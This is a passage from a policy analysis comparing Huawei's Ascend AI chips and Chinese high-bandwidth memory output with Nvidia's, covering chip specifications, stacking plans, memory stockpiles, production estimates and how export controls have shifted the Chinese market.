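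In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire puts the number of dies at nearly three million. CSIS reported about two million. Even that would be enough for a million 910Cs, but CSIS heard that only about 75% survived packaging, which would leave 750,000.

The 910C is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. McGuire points out that the 950 is weaker on paper than the chip before it, which could mean that TSMC made most or all of the earlier dies. Epoch AI attributes the decline to yield, saying Huawei chose smaller dies because it would now depend mainly on SMIC. Both explanations can be true, and in either case the 950 is better evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability.

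### How the Ascend 950 compares

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a request. The 950DT has faster memory for the second stage and for training. Huawei split the range largely because fast memory is scarce in China.

| | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began shipping | 2022 | Planned for late 2026 | 2025 |
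| Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | 1,980 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Trillion operations per second at 4 bits | No 4-bit mode | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4 | 8 |

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the 950DT, does arithmetic at half the speed of a chip that Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT at 8 bits and almost 7 times as fast at 4 bits. The B300's memory is only twice as fast, so the 950DT is more competitive at running finished models than at training new ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but it and other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

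The difference narrows further per dollar if the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. The Huawei price is a guess, however, and The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei had recently raised the chip's price by 60%. If $20,000 was the price before the increase, Nvidia's arithmetic advantage per dollar grows to about 5.4 times, and Nvidia also leads on memory speed per dollar.

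Huawei's chips also fall short of their announced or rated performance. The first card built on the 950PR offers 1,560 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and up to 112 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), but the company's roadmap had promised 2,000 trillion and 128 GB. Immature software reduces performance further. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C ran models at about 60% of the speed of an H100, compared with the roughly 80% implied by its specifications.

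### Joining thousands of chips

In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Xu (2025) repeated an earlier statement that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time. To build computing power from the nodes it could get, Huawei connected very large numbers of weaker chips so tightly that they work as one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD.

The SuperPoD that Huawei launched in March 2025 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, which cover 1,000 square metres. Nvidia's standard rack has 72 chips. At 4-bit precision, a full Atlas 950 has the same rated computing speed as about 17 racks of Nvidia B300s, or some 1,200 chips.

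Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack system, which uses a newer chip called Rubin. That rack holds 72 Rubin packages, and the Atlas 950 would need about 114 times as many chips. By Huawei's comparison, then, one Rubin package has about as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950s.

The larger machine gives a single job more memory and computing power, which is an advantage for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips reduces how much each chip has to store and compute. The messages between chips are short, so latency matters more than bandwidth. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

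All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips but cannot do so with 8,192. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full machine. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that other traffic may be filling. Huawei advertises 1 terabyte per second in each direction for each chip, but that is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and data may reach distant chips at a much lower rate. Huawei's software has to keep heavy traffic among neighbouring chips, which some workloads do not allow.

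A system of this size also takes more power, floor space and optical equipment than a smaller one with the same performance, and it has more parts that can fail. Most importantly, joining chips does not increase the number available. McGuire calculates that even under aggressive assumptions about its output, Huawei could build only about 600 Atlas 950s by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 rack systems. SuperPoDs can help a favoured Chinese lab train a large model, but they add little to China's total computing power.

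Huawei has not published the measurements needed to determine how well its network performs, such as the data rate between the two halves of a full machine. Good results from a large training run would be stronger evidence than the rated totals.

### Stacking logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies. Its technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and joins them through millions of tiny vertical connections. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many can fit in a given area, and signals that used to cross the chip on long wires can pass directly to the other layer.

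Tingbo He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, gives the details for the company's first folded chip, a phone processor. The process joins copper pads on two wafers directly, without solder, in a step called hybrid bonding. The pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 on some of the most advanced commercial logic chips. Huawei counts 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million on the previous model. (These figures are not comparable with Epoch AI's 113 million for N+3, because the two count differently.)

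Tingbo He, who heads Huawei's chip business, answers critics who expected stacked logic to overheat by arguing that shorter wires save power, because a chip uses more energy moving signals along wires than switching transistors. Huawei also used the extra transistors to add parallel units that run slower and at a lower voltage, which saves power because power rises with the square of voltage. At the same performance as in the previous chip, the AI processor used 66% less power and the graphics processor 58% less. At full speed, though, both gave off more heat per square millimetre than in the old chip. One signal-processing block did so even at equal performance, because its area had shrunk by a larger proportion than its power use.

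The folded chip went on sale in October 2026 in the most expensive of Huawei's new phones. A teardown described by Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, found that the lower die is mostly cache (on-chip memory) and the circuits that connect the chip to the outside. That makes the density figure less impressive, since memory cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does. Bùi (2026), in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, likens the design to an existing method of stacking cache but still calls the results impressive. The phone is good evidence that Huawei can bond dies very finely in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that it can divide the arithmetic units of an AI chip between two layers.

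Stacking is also much harder for an AI chip than for a phone processor, which draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend chip draws hundreds. Stacking also lowers yield, because both layers must work. At the 70% yield per die in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone stacks would work. At the same defect density, only about 12% of stacks made from 400 mm² dies would work, and only 1 to 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies, before counting any bonding failures.

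A manufacturer could avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and stacking only the good ones. But Tingbo He explains that placing individual dies is too imprecise for LogicFolding, so Huawei bonds whole wafers. As a result, a good die can end up bonded to a defective one.

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. By 2031, Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to reach a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Some news reports overstated this as a plan to make 1.4 nm chips. The transistors would still be 5 nm-class devices in a stack, and Epoch AI expects the result to fall short of a true 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

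Even Huawei's density target for phone chips requires a jump, from 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 to 400 million in 2031, after a slow rise from 238 million in 2026. Two full layers of today's logic would give about 310 million, so Huawei needs a third layer, denser circuits or both. Extra layers may bring diminishing returns. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) finds that four tiers of transistors bring much smaller gains in logic than in memory, because logic needs irregular wiring and the vertical connections take up space. The paper studies transistors built one above another, and Huawei's bonded dies may behave differently.

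One clear advantage of the plan for Huawei is that the export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, including the machines that join whole wafers. They do cover some of the equipment for the deep vertical connections that a taller stack needs. But Nvidia can stack logic too. Its Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies from a 1.6 nm-class process. If so, it would have nearly four times the transistor density of that year's Ascend chip, two years before Huawei begins to stack its own logic.

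### A Chinese EUV machine

The other way past SMIC's limit is to build an EUV lithography machine in China. In early 2025, CSIS described two Huawei equipment laboratories, in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Huawei was investing about $1.66 billion in the Shanghai site and had hired veterans of ASML, TSMC and the big American toolmakers. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted it to make chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

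Generating the light is an achievement, but the machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and must align each layer to within a few nanometres, at high speed, for months on end. A factory then has to learn to use it. In September 2026 Epoch AI still thought China's own advanced lithography machines would probably not arrive until after 2030. A prototype that printed a few working chips in 2028 would be consistent with that forecast, but a production line running that year would not.

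### How far behind Huawei will stay

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It bases this on Huawei's own plans, in which the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to come close to the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. McGuire had reached a similar view in December 2025. He estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. His starting figure is lower than Epoch AI's figure of seven because he compared the American chips with Huawei's 910C.

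Nvidia's performance lead over Huawei can grow as a multiple even if Huawei stays the same number of years behind. If Huawei always matches what Nvidia sold four years earlier, the multiple equals Nvidia's improvement over those four years, so it grows when Nvidia improves faster. Writers who disagree about whether Huawei is falling behind or keeping pace may be looking at the same chips.

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its Ascend 960 chip, which it had promised for the end of 2027. It now plans to launch the 960DT version in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The chairman of its supervisory board told new staff that Huawei was closing the gap through chip architecture. Huawei also admitted that its supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls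 Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

Huawei's new roadmap also implies a sevenfold performance gain over two generations, up from fourfold in the earlier one, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. They attribute part of the gain to a design that does more low-precision arithmetic with the same silicon. If the target refers to 4-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 970 would reach about 14,000 trillion operations per second in 2028, roughly equal to Nvidia's B300 of 2025, which would put Huawei three years behind instead of four. Somala and Bye knew of the new roadmap and still expected a lag of around four years through 2030.

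The forecast is most secure on transistor density, because a new process takes years to develop and SMIC's next one offers only about 20% more. It is less secure on packaging and architecture, where Huawei has just shown that it can change its plans by several quarters. The forecast would be contradicted if Huawei sold a folded Ascend chip in volume before 2030 with arithmetic units on both layers, or if SMIC had a process well beyond 137 million transistors per square millimetre by 2028. Huawei could also gain ground if Nvidia fell behind schedule, and Nvidia's densest planned racks have reportedly been delayed to 2028 already.

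The first test will come soon. If Huawei ships the 960DT in quantity by the end of March 2027, and independent measurements confirm that it is twice as fast as the 950, Huawei's faster schedule will deserve more weight than Epoch AI gives it. If the 960DT is delayed, or another product falls short of its announced figures as the first 950PR card did, the forecasters are more likely to be right.

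## High-bandwidth memory and the size of China's chip output

Huawei needs both working logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make Ascend chips. Each Ascend 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks of HBM. SMIC can probably make more logic dies than Huawei has memory for, so China's output of AI chips currently depends mainly on how many HBM stacks it can make, buy or smuggle.

### Building a stack

To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer etches deep holes in a wafer of DRAM dies and fills them with copper to carry signals and power between layers. It grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper, and cuts it into dies. It then stacks eight or more dies on a base die, usually joining them with tiny solder bumps.

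Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are hard to assemble because thin dies crack and warp, heat strains the joints, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. The dies are also harder to make than ordinary DRAM because they are larger and must perform better. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-layer stacks are good and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. These figures are for HBM3, which came after HBM2E and before HBM3E and HBM4.

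Taller stacks have a lower success rate. If every layer has the same chance of being added correctly, a 70% success rate for eight-layer stacks implies about 96% for each layer, and only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work. HBM also takes more wafers than ordinary DRAM, which provides more than three times as many bits per wafer, according to Wang and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

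As with Huawei's stacked logic, American controls cover little of the equipment needed to make HBM beyond the machines for the vertical connections. Epoch AI notes that even those controls have a gap, because America's Lam Research cannot freely sell its machines for etching the holes for these connections, while Japan's Tokyo Electron can. CXMT can therefore keep adding HBM production lines, though with less choice of equipment than its South Korean rivals.

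### Is memory really the limit?

The case for memory as the main constraint comes largely from SemiAnalysis. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) forecast that SMIC would make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but that Huawei would finish only 805,000 chips of both types, even with dies from TSMC, because it lacked memory for the rest. The report also noted that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC.

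A rough calculation supports them. At the defect rate used earlier for the Ascend 950, SMIC would get about 25 of these chips from a wafer, so a million chips a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even with heavy losses in packaging, Huawei would need less than a tenth of that capacity. The calculation could overstate what SMIC can produce, because its capacity and yield on the 950's process are not public.

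TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes advanced logic, HBM and packaging as all severely constrained, rather than singling out memory. If logic or packaging is scarcer than memory, estimates based on memory will overstate Chinese output.

### The thirteen million stacks

In December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM and gave exporters four weeks to comply. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, so it had plenty to offer Chinese buyers. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied those buyers with 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

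The four weeks' notice therefore greatly weakened the policy. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, 7 million memory stacks are enough for 700,000 910C chips, nearly as many chips as Huawei made in all of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates how quickly Huawei used the stockpile, assuming it received 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Those chips contain 97 million GB, but Huawei would have used about 122 million GB to make them because some packages failed. This left 45 million GB at the start of 2026, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up during the year.

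Foreign memory also kept arriving after the deadline. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in other countries who put HBM into partly assembled products that they can still ship to China, where companies remove the memory and reuse it. Epoch AI estimates the quantity from unexplained revenue jumps at two Samsung memory distributors that analysts suspect of such sales. It divides the extra revenue by an assumed price of $15 per GB and calls the result highly speculative. By this estimate, the memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile to make 150,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

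### What Chinese factories make

Once the stockpile is gone, CXMT will be China's main legal source of HBM. It is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker but has been slow to produce HBM. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners and planned large-scale production for 2026. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that CXMT had aimed to launch in the first half of 2026 but had not placed mass-production orders. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 steadily and might skip to HBM3E.

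The newest evidence is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026). Two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's yield on HBM3E at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory, and HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

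A yield of 20 to 30% is poor, but it is no worse than Wang and colleagues had assumed for the easier HBM3. They forecast that CXMT will expand its HBM capacity quickly:

| End of year | CXMT's wafers for HBM, per month | Approximate share of its DRAM capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT has a financial reason to go slowly on HBM. The AI boom has made ordinary memory scarce too, and CXMT earned a gross margin of 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). Every wafer it moves to HBM is one it can't use for ordinary DRAM, which it could sell at a higher profit. CXMT's share-offering prospectus did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless forecast rapid growth, partly because they expect the Chinese government to press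 for it.

Much less is known about XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by matching each source of memory to a chip that can use it. The stockpile is mostly HBM2E, which suits the 910C but lacks the speed and capacity that the 950DT needs. The 950PR appears to use a slower memory similar to the LPDDR in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

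Converting the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), at about 0.8 for a 910C and 0.5 for either version of the 950, gives these totals:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
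| Total | | 1.5 million | About 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average six to seven times as powerful, so Nvidia's output provides roughly 25 times as much computing power. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

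The table also shows that Huawei still depends on foreign memory. Stockpiled and smuggled HBM accounts for about 44% of the compute, and Chinese HBM for only 14%.

The figure of 240,000 chips may be too high for 2026. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. If CXMT only starts HBM3E production in November or December, finished Ascends won't have that memory until spring 2027. Huawei would then need HBM3 from CXMT for its 2026 chips, and reports conflict on whether CXMT is making HBM3 in volume. But removing all 240,000 chips would only raise the gap from about 26 to 30.

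### The gap with Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make if it had no stockpile, no smuggled memory and no chips with slower memory. It uses SemiAnalysis's capacity forecasts to estimate how much usable HBM would be produced, and assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It then compares how much usable HBM Huawei and Nvidia each get and how much compute each builds per gigabyte.

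| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The gap of 200 covers only what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM, while the gap of 25 covers everything it is expected to ship. For an all-Chinese supply chain, the gap is about 46, because Chinese factories can also make the slower memory used in the 950PR. Adding the 750,000 950PR chips back brings the total to about 495,000 H100e.

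By 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100 equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, only slightly more than its total for 2026. Nvidia's output would meanwhile have risen to nearly 100 million. Huawei would have replaced its foreign memory, but its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's, down from almost 4%.

### From a memory shortage to weak chips

Between 2026 and 2028, Chinese memory makers close most of the part of the gap that comes from memory supply, as the table shows. Huawei still falls short because Nvidia will pair each gigabyte of memory with much more compute. Memory would still limit how many chips Huawei can finish in 2028, but each extra stack would give Huawei less compute than Nvidia could get from it.

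Keeping HBM out of China therefore has a large effect now, while Chinese factories make so little of it. Later, more depends on the chipmaking-equipment controls that hold SMIC to an older process and so limit what Huawei can build around its memory. Epoch AI illustrates this with a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, for more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's.

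Huawei could respond by putting more logic and less memory in each chip, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC. It could also make more chips with ordinary memory. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in Huawei's longer-term roadmap, but Huawei has since announced a PR version of its next chip, the 960. If that version also uses slower memory, the forecast based on HBM alone will understate Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028.

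Nvidia's ninefold advantage in 2028 also depends partly on a guess about the memory in the Rubin Ultra, a chip that does not exist yet. Early reports gave it 1 TB, but Nvidia is now considering much less because HBM is scarce everywhere, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. With 1 TB per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same supply of memory, and the total gap would be roughly 25 instead of 100. The reported cuts make that unlikely, but the 2028 figure is still sensitive to this one design decision.

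The gap is also narrower in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. Bandwidth is a better guide than arithmetic capacity to how well each side can run finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's total bandwidth will be 71 times Huawei's in 2026 and 32 times in 2028.

### An optimistic 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and other Chinese companies are expanding too. Some estimates put China's total at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. In a more generous scenario, Epoch AI assumes 2 million, with 30% going to HBM. That would give China 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026, and Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030.

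Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's. But Huawei's output would have grown at least twelvefold in two years, the kind of late surge that critics of the controls predict.

SMIC might not be able to make enough processors to use that much memory. At the earlier estimate of nearly 13 H100e per wafer, 12 to 18 million H100e would take some 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's entire advanced capacity will be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Phone processors would compete for that capacity, so SMIC would have to expand further, improve its yields or get more compute from each wafer.

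### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI's forecasts for Chinese HBM depend heavily on SemiAnalysis, whose writers openly argue for tighter controls. According to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, industry sources told ET News that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, more than twice the share SemiAnalysis gives for 2026. If so, the gap with Chinese HBM alone would be about 85 instead of 200. The overall gap would fall only from about 26 to 22, because Chinese HBM supplies so little of Huawei's 2026 output.

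SemiAnalysis has already underestimated Huawei once. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year and thought Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more of it. A year later, Epoch AI estimated the number at 1.5 million. The stockpile had lasted longer than expected, and Huawei had designed a chip that did not need HBM. Huawei used the chip's slower memory for the first stage of answering a request, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

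Other forecasts count different things, so they differ less than they seem to. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's total but is a company target. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reported a forecast of more than a million chips from two Chinese companies. McGuire was more pessimistic about compute and wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. None of these forecasts shows Huawei coming close to Nvidia in the next two years.

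Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other companies on both sides. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces 80% of China's AI compute, and that Cambricon, Alibaba and others produce the rest. Including them would raise the Chinese total to about 1.1 million H100e and cut Nvidia's lead to a factor of 21. But Nvidia uses only about half of the world's HBM, and much of the rest goes to American designers such as Google. If all the remaining HBM supported as much compute per gigabyte as Nvidia's share does, American designers' lead over Chinese designers would be closer to a factor of 40.

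Prices and sales plans suggest that the shortage is real. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

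### Counting chips from above

As another check, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to estimate how much computing equipment each building on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could power. They identified the cooling units on and around each building and estimated how much heat these could remove. They excluded one zone with too little cooling for modern AI servers, which left four buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour indicated that three of the four were running.

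Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Horinger contained from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened, allowing four months for delivery and installation. Their central estimate is about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The central estimate is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

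The result fits Epoch AI's production estimate but does little to confirm it. Cottier and Bye work for Epoch AI and took the mix of chips from its sales figures, so an error in those figures would affect both. Horinger holds only about 11% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had sold by March 2026. Cottier and Bye's search of Chinese data centres found just two others likely to be as large, which leaves most of the chips unaccounted for. Finding many more sites of this size by satellite would suggest that Huawei had made more chips than Epoch AI thinks.

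Horinger's growth will also depend on Huawei's weaker new chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building with room for 100,000 Ascend 950 chips should open. Assuming 76% of its racks are full, that building would add only about 37,000 H100e, slightly less than the most recently opened building, which holds far fewer chips.

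## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, yet Huawei cannot make enough of them to meet Chinese demand. Critics of the controls argue that Washington created much of this demand by cutting buyers off from Nvidia's chips. They expect China to end up with better chips than it would have had without the controls, because its chipmakers gain sales, software written by their new customers, and extra state support.

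In a moderate version of this argument, Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a House committee that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term (Chan 2026). Buyers can switch to weaker Chinese chips without making those chips much better, so the switch and the improvement each need their own evidence.

### Who replaced Nvidia

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, according to its chief executive in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34%, according to the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese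 suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

| Share of the Chinese market | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls (Nvidia) | 95% | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 (Bernstein, a brokerage) | About 40% | About 40% | Not given |
| 2025 (IDC) | Not given | About 20% | 41% |
| First half of 2026 (IDC) | 34% | 28% | At least 47% |
| Forecast for 2026 (Bernstein) | 8% | 50% | Not given |

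The estimates agree on the direction but not on the amount. If Bernstein counts chips, as IDC does, its forecast of an 8% share for Nvidia is almost certainly too low. Chinese buyers would have to take 8.5 million chips over the full year for Nvidia's first-half shipments alone to make up 8% of the total, and IDC's figures imply that they took only about 2 million in the first half.

Huawei did not replace every chip that Nvidia stopped supplying. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by no more than 270,000. But these counts may understate Huawei's contribution, because many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought in early 2025 were presumably H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls. On paper, Huawei's 910C does arithmetic more than five times as fast as the H20, so the controls made it much easier for Huawei to compete with Nvidia.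 The same comparison is harder to make for 2026 because IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34% market share, or whether they include its newest chips, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

Companies have switched suppliers in other industries too. A study by Crosignani and colleagues, described by the Japanese research institute RIETI (2025), found that Chinese firms on the Entity List cut ties with American suppliers and took on new Chinese ones. The American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on the list.

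### What the extra demand pays for

Demand for AI chips in China already exceeds supply, according to an analyst quoted by ABC News, so more customers do not immediately lead to more chips. If Nvidia could sell freely in China again, Huawei would probably still sell most of its chips, but at lower prices. For now, the controls help Huawei mainly by letting it charge more. Over several years, assured demand also makes it less risky for Huawei and its suppliers to build factories.

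Higher profits can pay for research, but Huawei was already spending heavily on it. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, report that Huawei's research and development (R&D) budget grew about 19% a year, from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018. It grew 30% in 2019, when the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, and then about 7% a year, reaching 161.5 billion in 2022. These totals also cover phones and network equipment, so Huawei could have moved money into AI chips without changing the totals.

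Smaller chip designers may owe more to the protected market. At least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have passed 10,000 shipments or orders, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But these companies can struggle to make as many chips as they hope to sell. Chan cites a plan by Cambricon, one of the largest, to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but the company's 5% share of the market in the first half implies only about 100,000.

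### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Customers can improve a chip by using it, mostly by helping to improve its software. AI developers usually write models in a framework that relies on small programs, called kernels, to carry out each operation on a particular chip. For Nvidia's chips, these kernels are part of CUDA, a software platform that developers have been refining since 2007. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. When a lab moves a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, its engineers may find that a kernel they need is missing from CANN or runs slowly. They or Huawei's staff then write a better one, which later customers can use. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source, which would let outside developers do more of this work.

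That month, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips. The company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept trying to use Ascend to run the model. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

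Training is a harder test of chips than running models, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks and one faulty chip can halt the run. If a chip fails while answering a user's question, another can take over. Chinese labs can therefore adopt Ascend for running models long before they trust it for training. The 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia are for running models. Using them will improve CANN's kernels for that purpose, but will do less to fix the problems that made DeepSeek's training run fail.

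Some developers have trained models on Chinese chips. In 2025, Huawei's researchers described training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 of its Ascend chips. In January 2026, the Chinese lab Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator trained entirely on Huawei hardware. These models show that Huawei's own engineers and at least some outside labs can train on Ascend. But neither was a frontier language model, and Nvidia still dominated frontier training in China in July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

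Huawei has also made it easier to switch from Nvidia. Chan notes that Huawei's 950PR chip is more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, than earlier Ascend chips were. This should win customers sooner, but customers can also keep writing CUDA-style software, which would make it easier for them to return to Nvidia if both governments allowed it.

### Beijing's money and pressure

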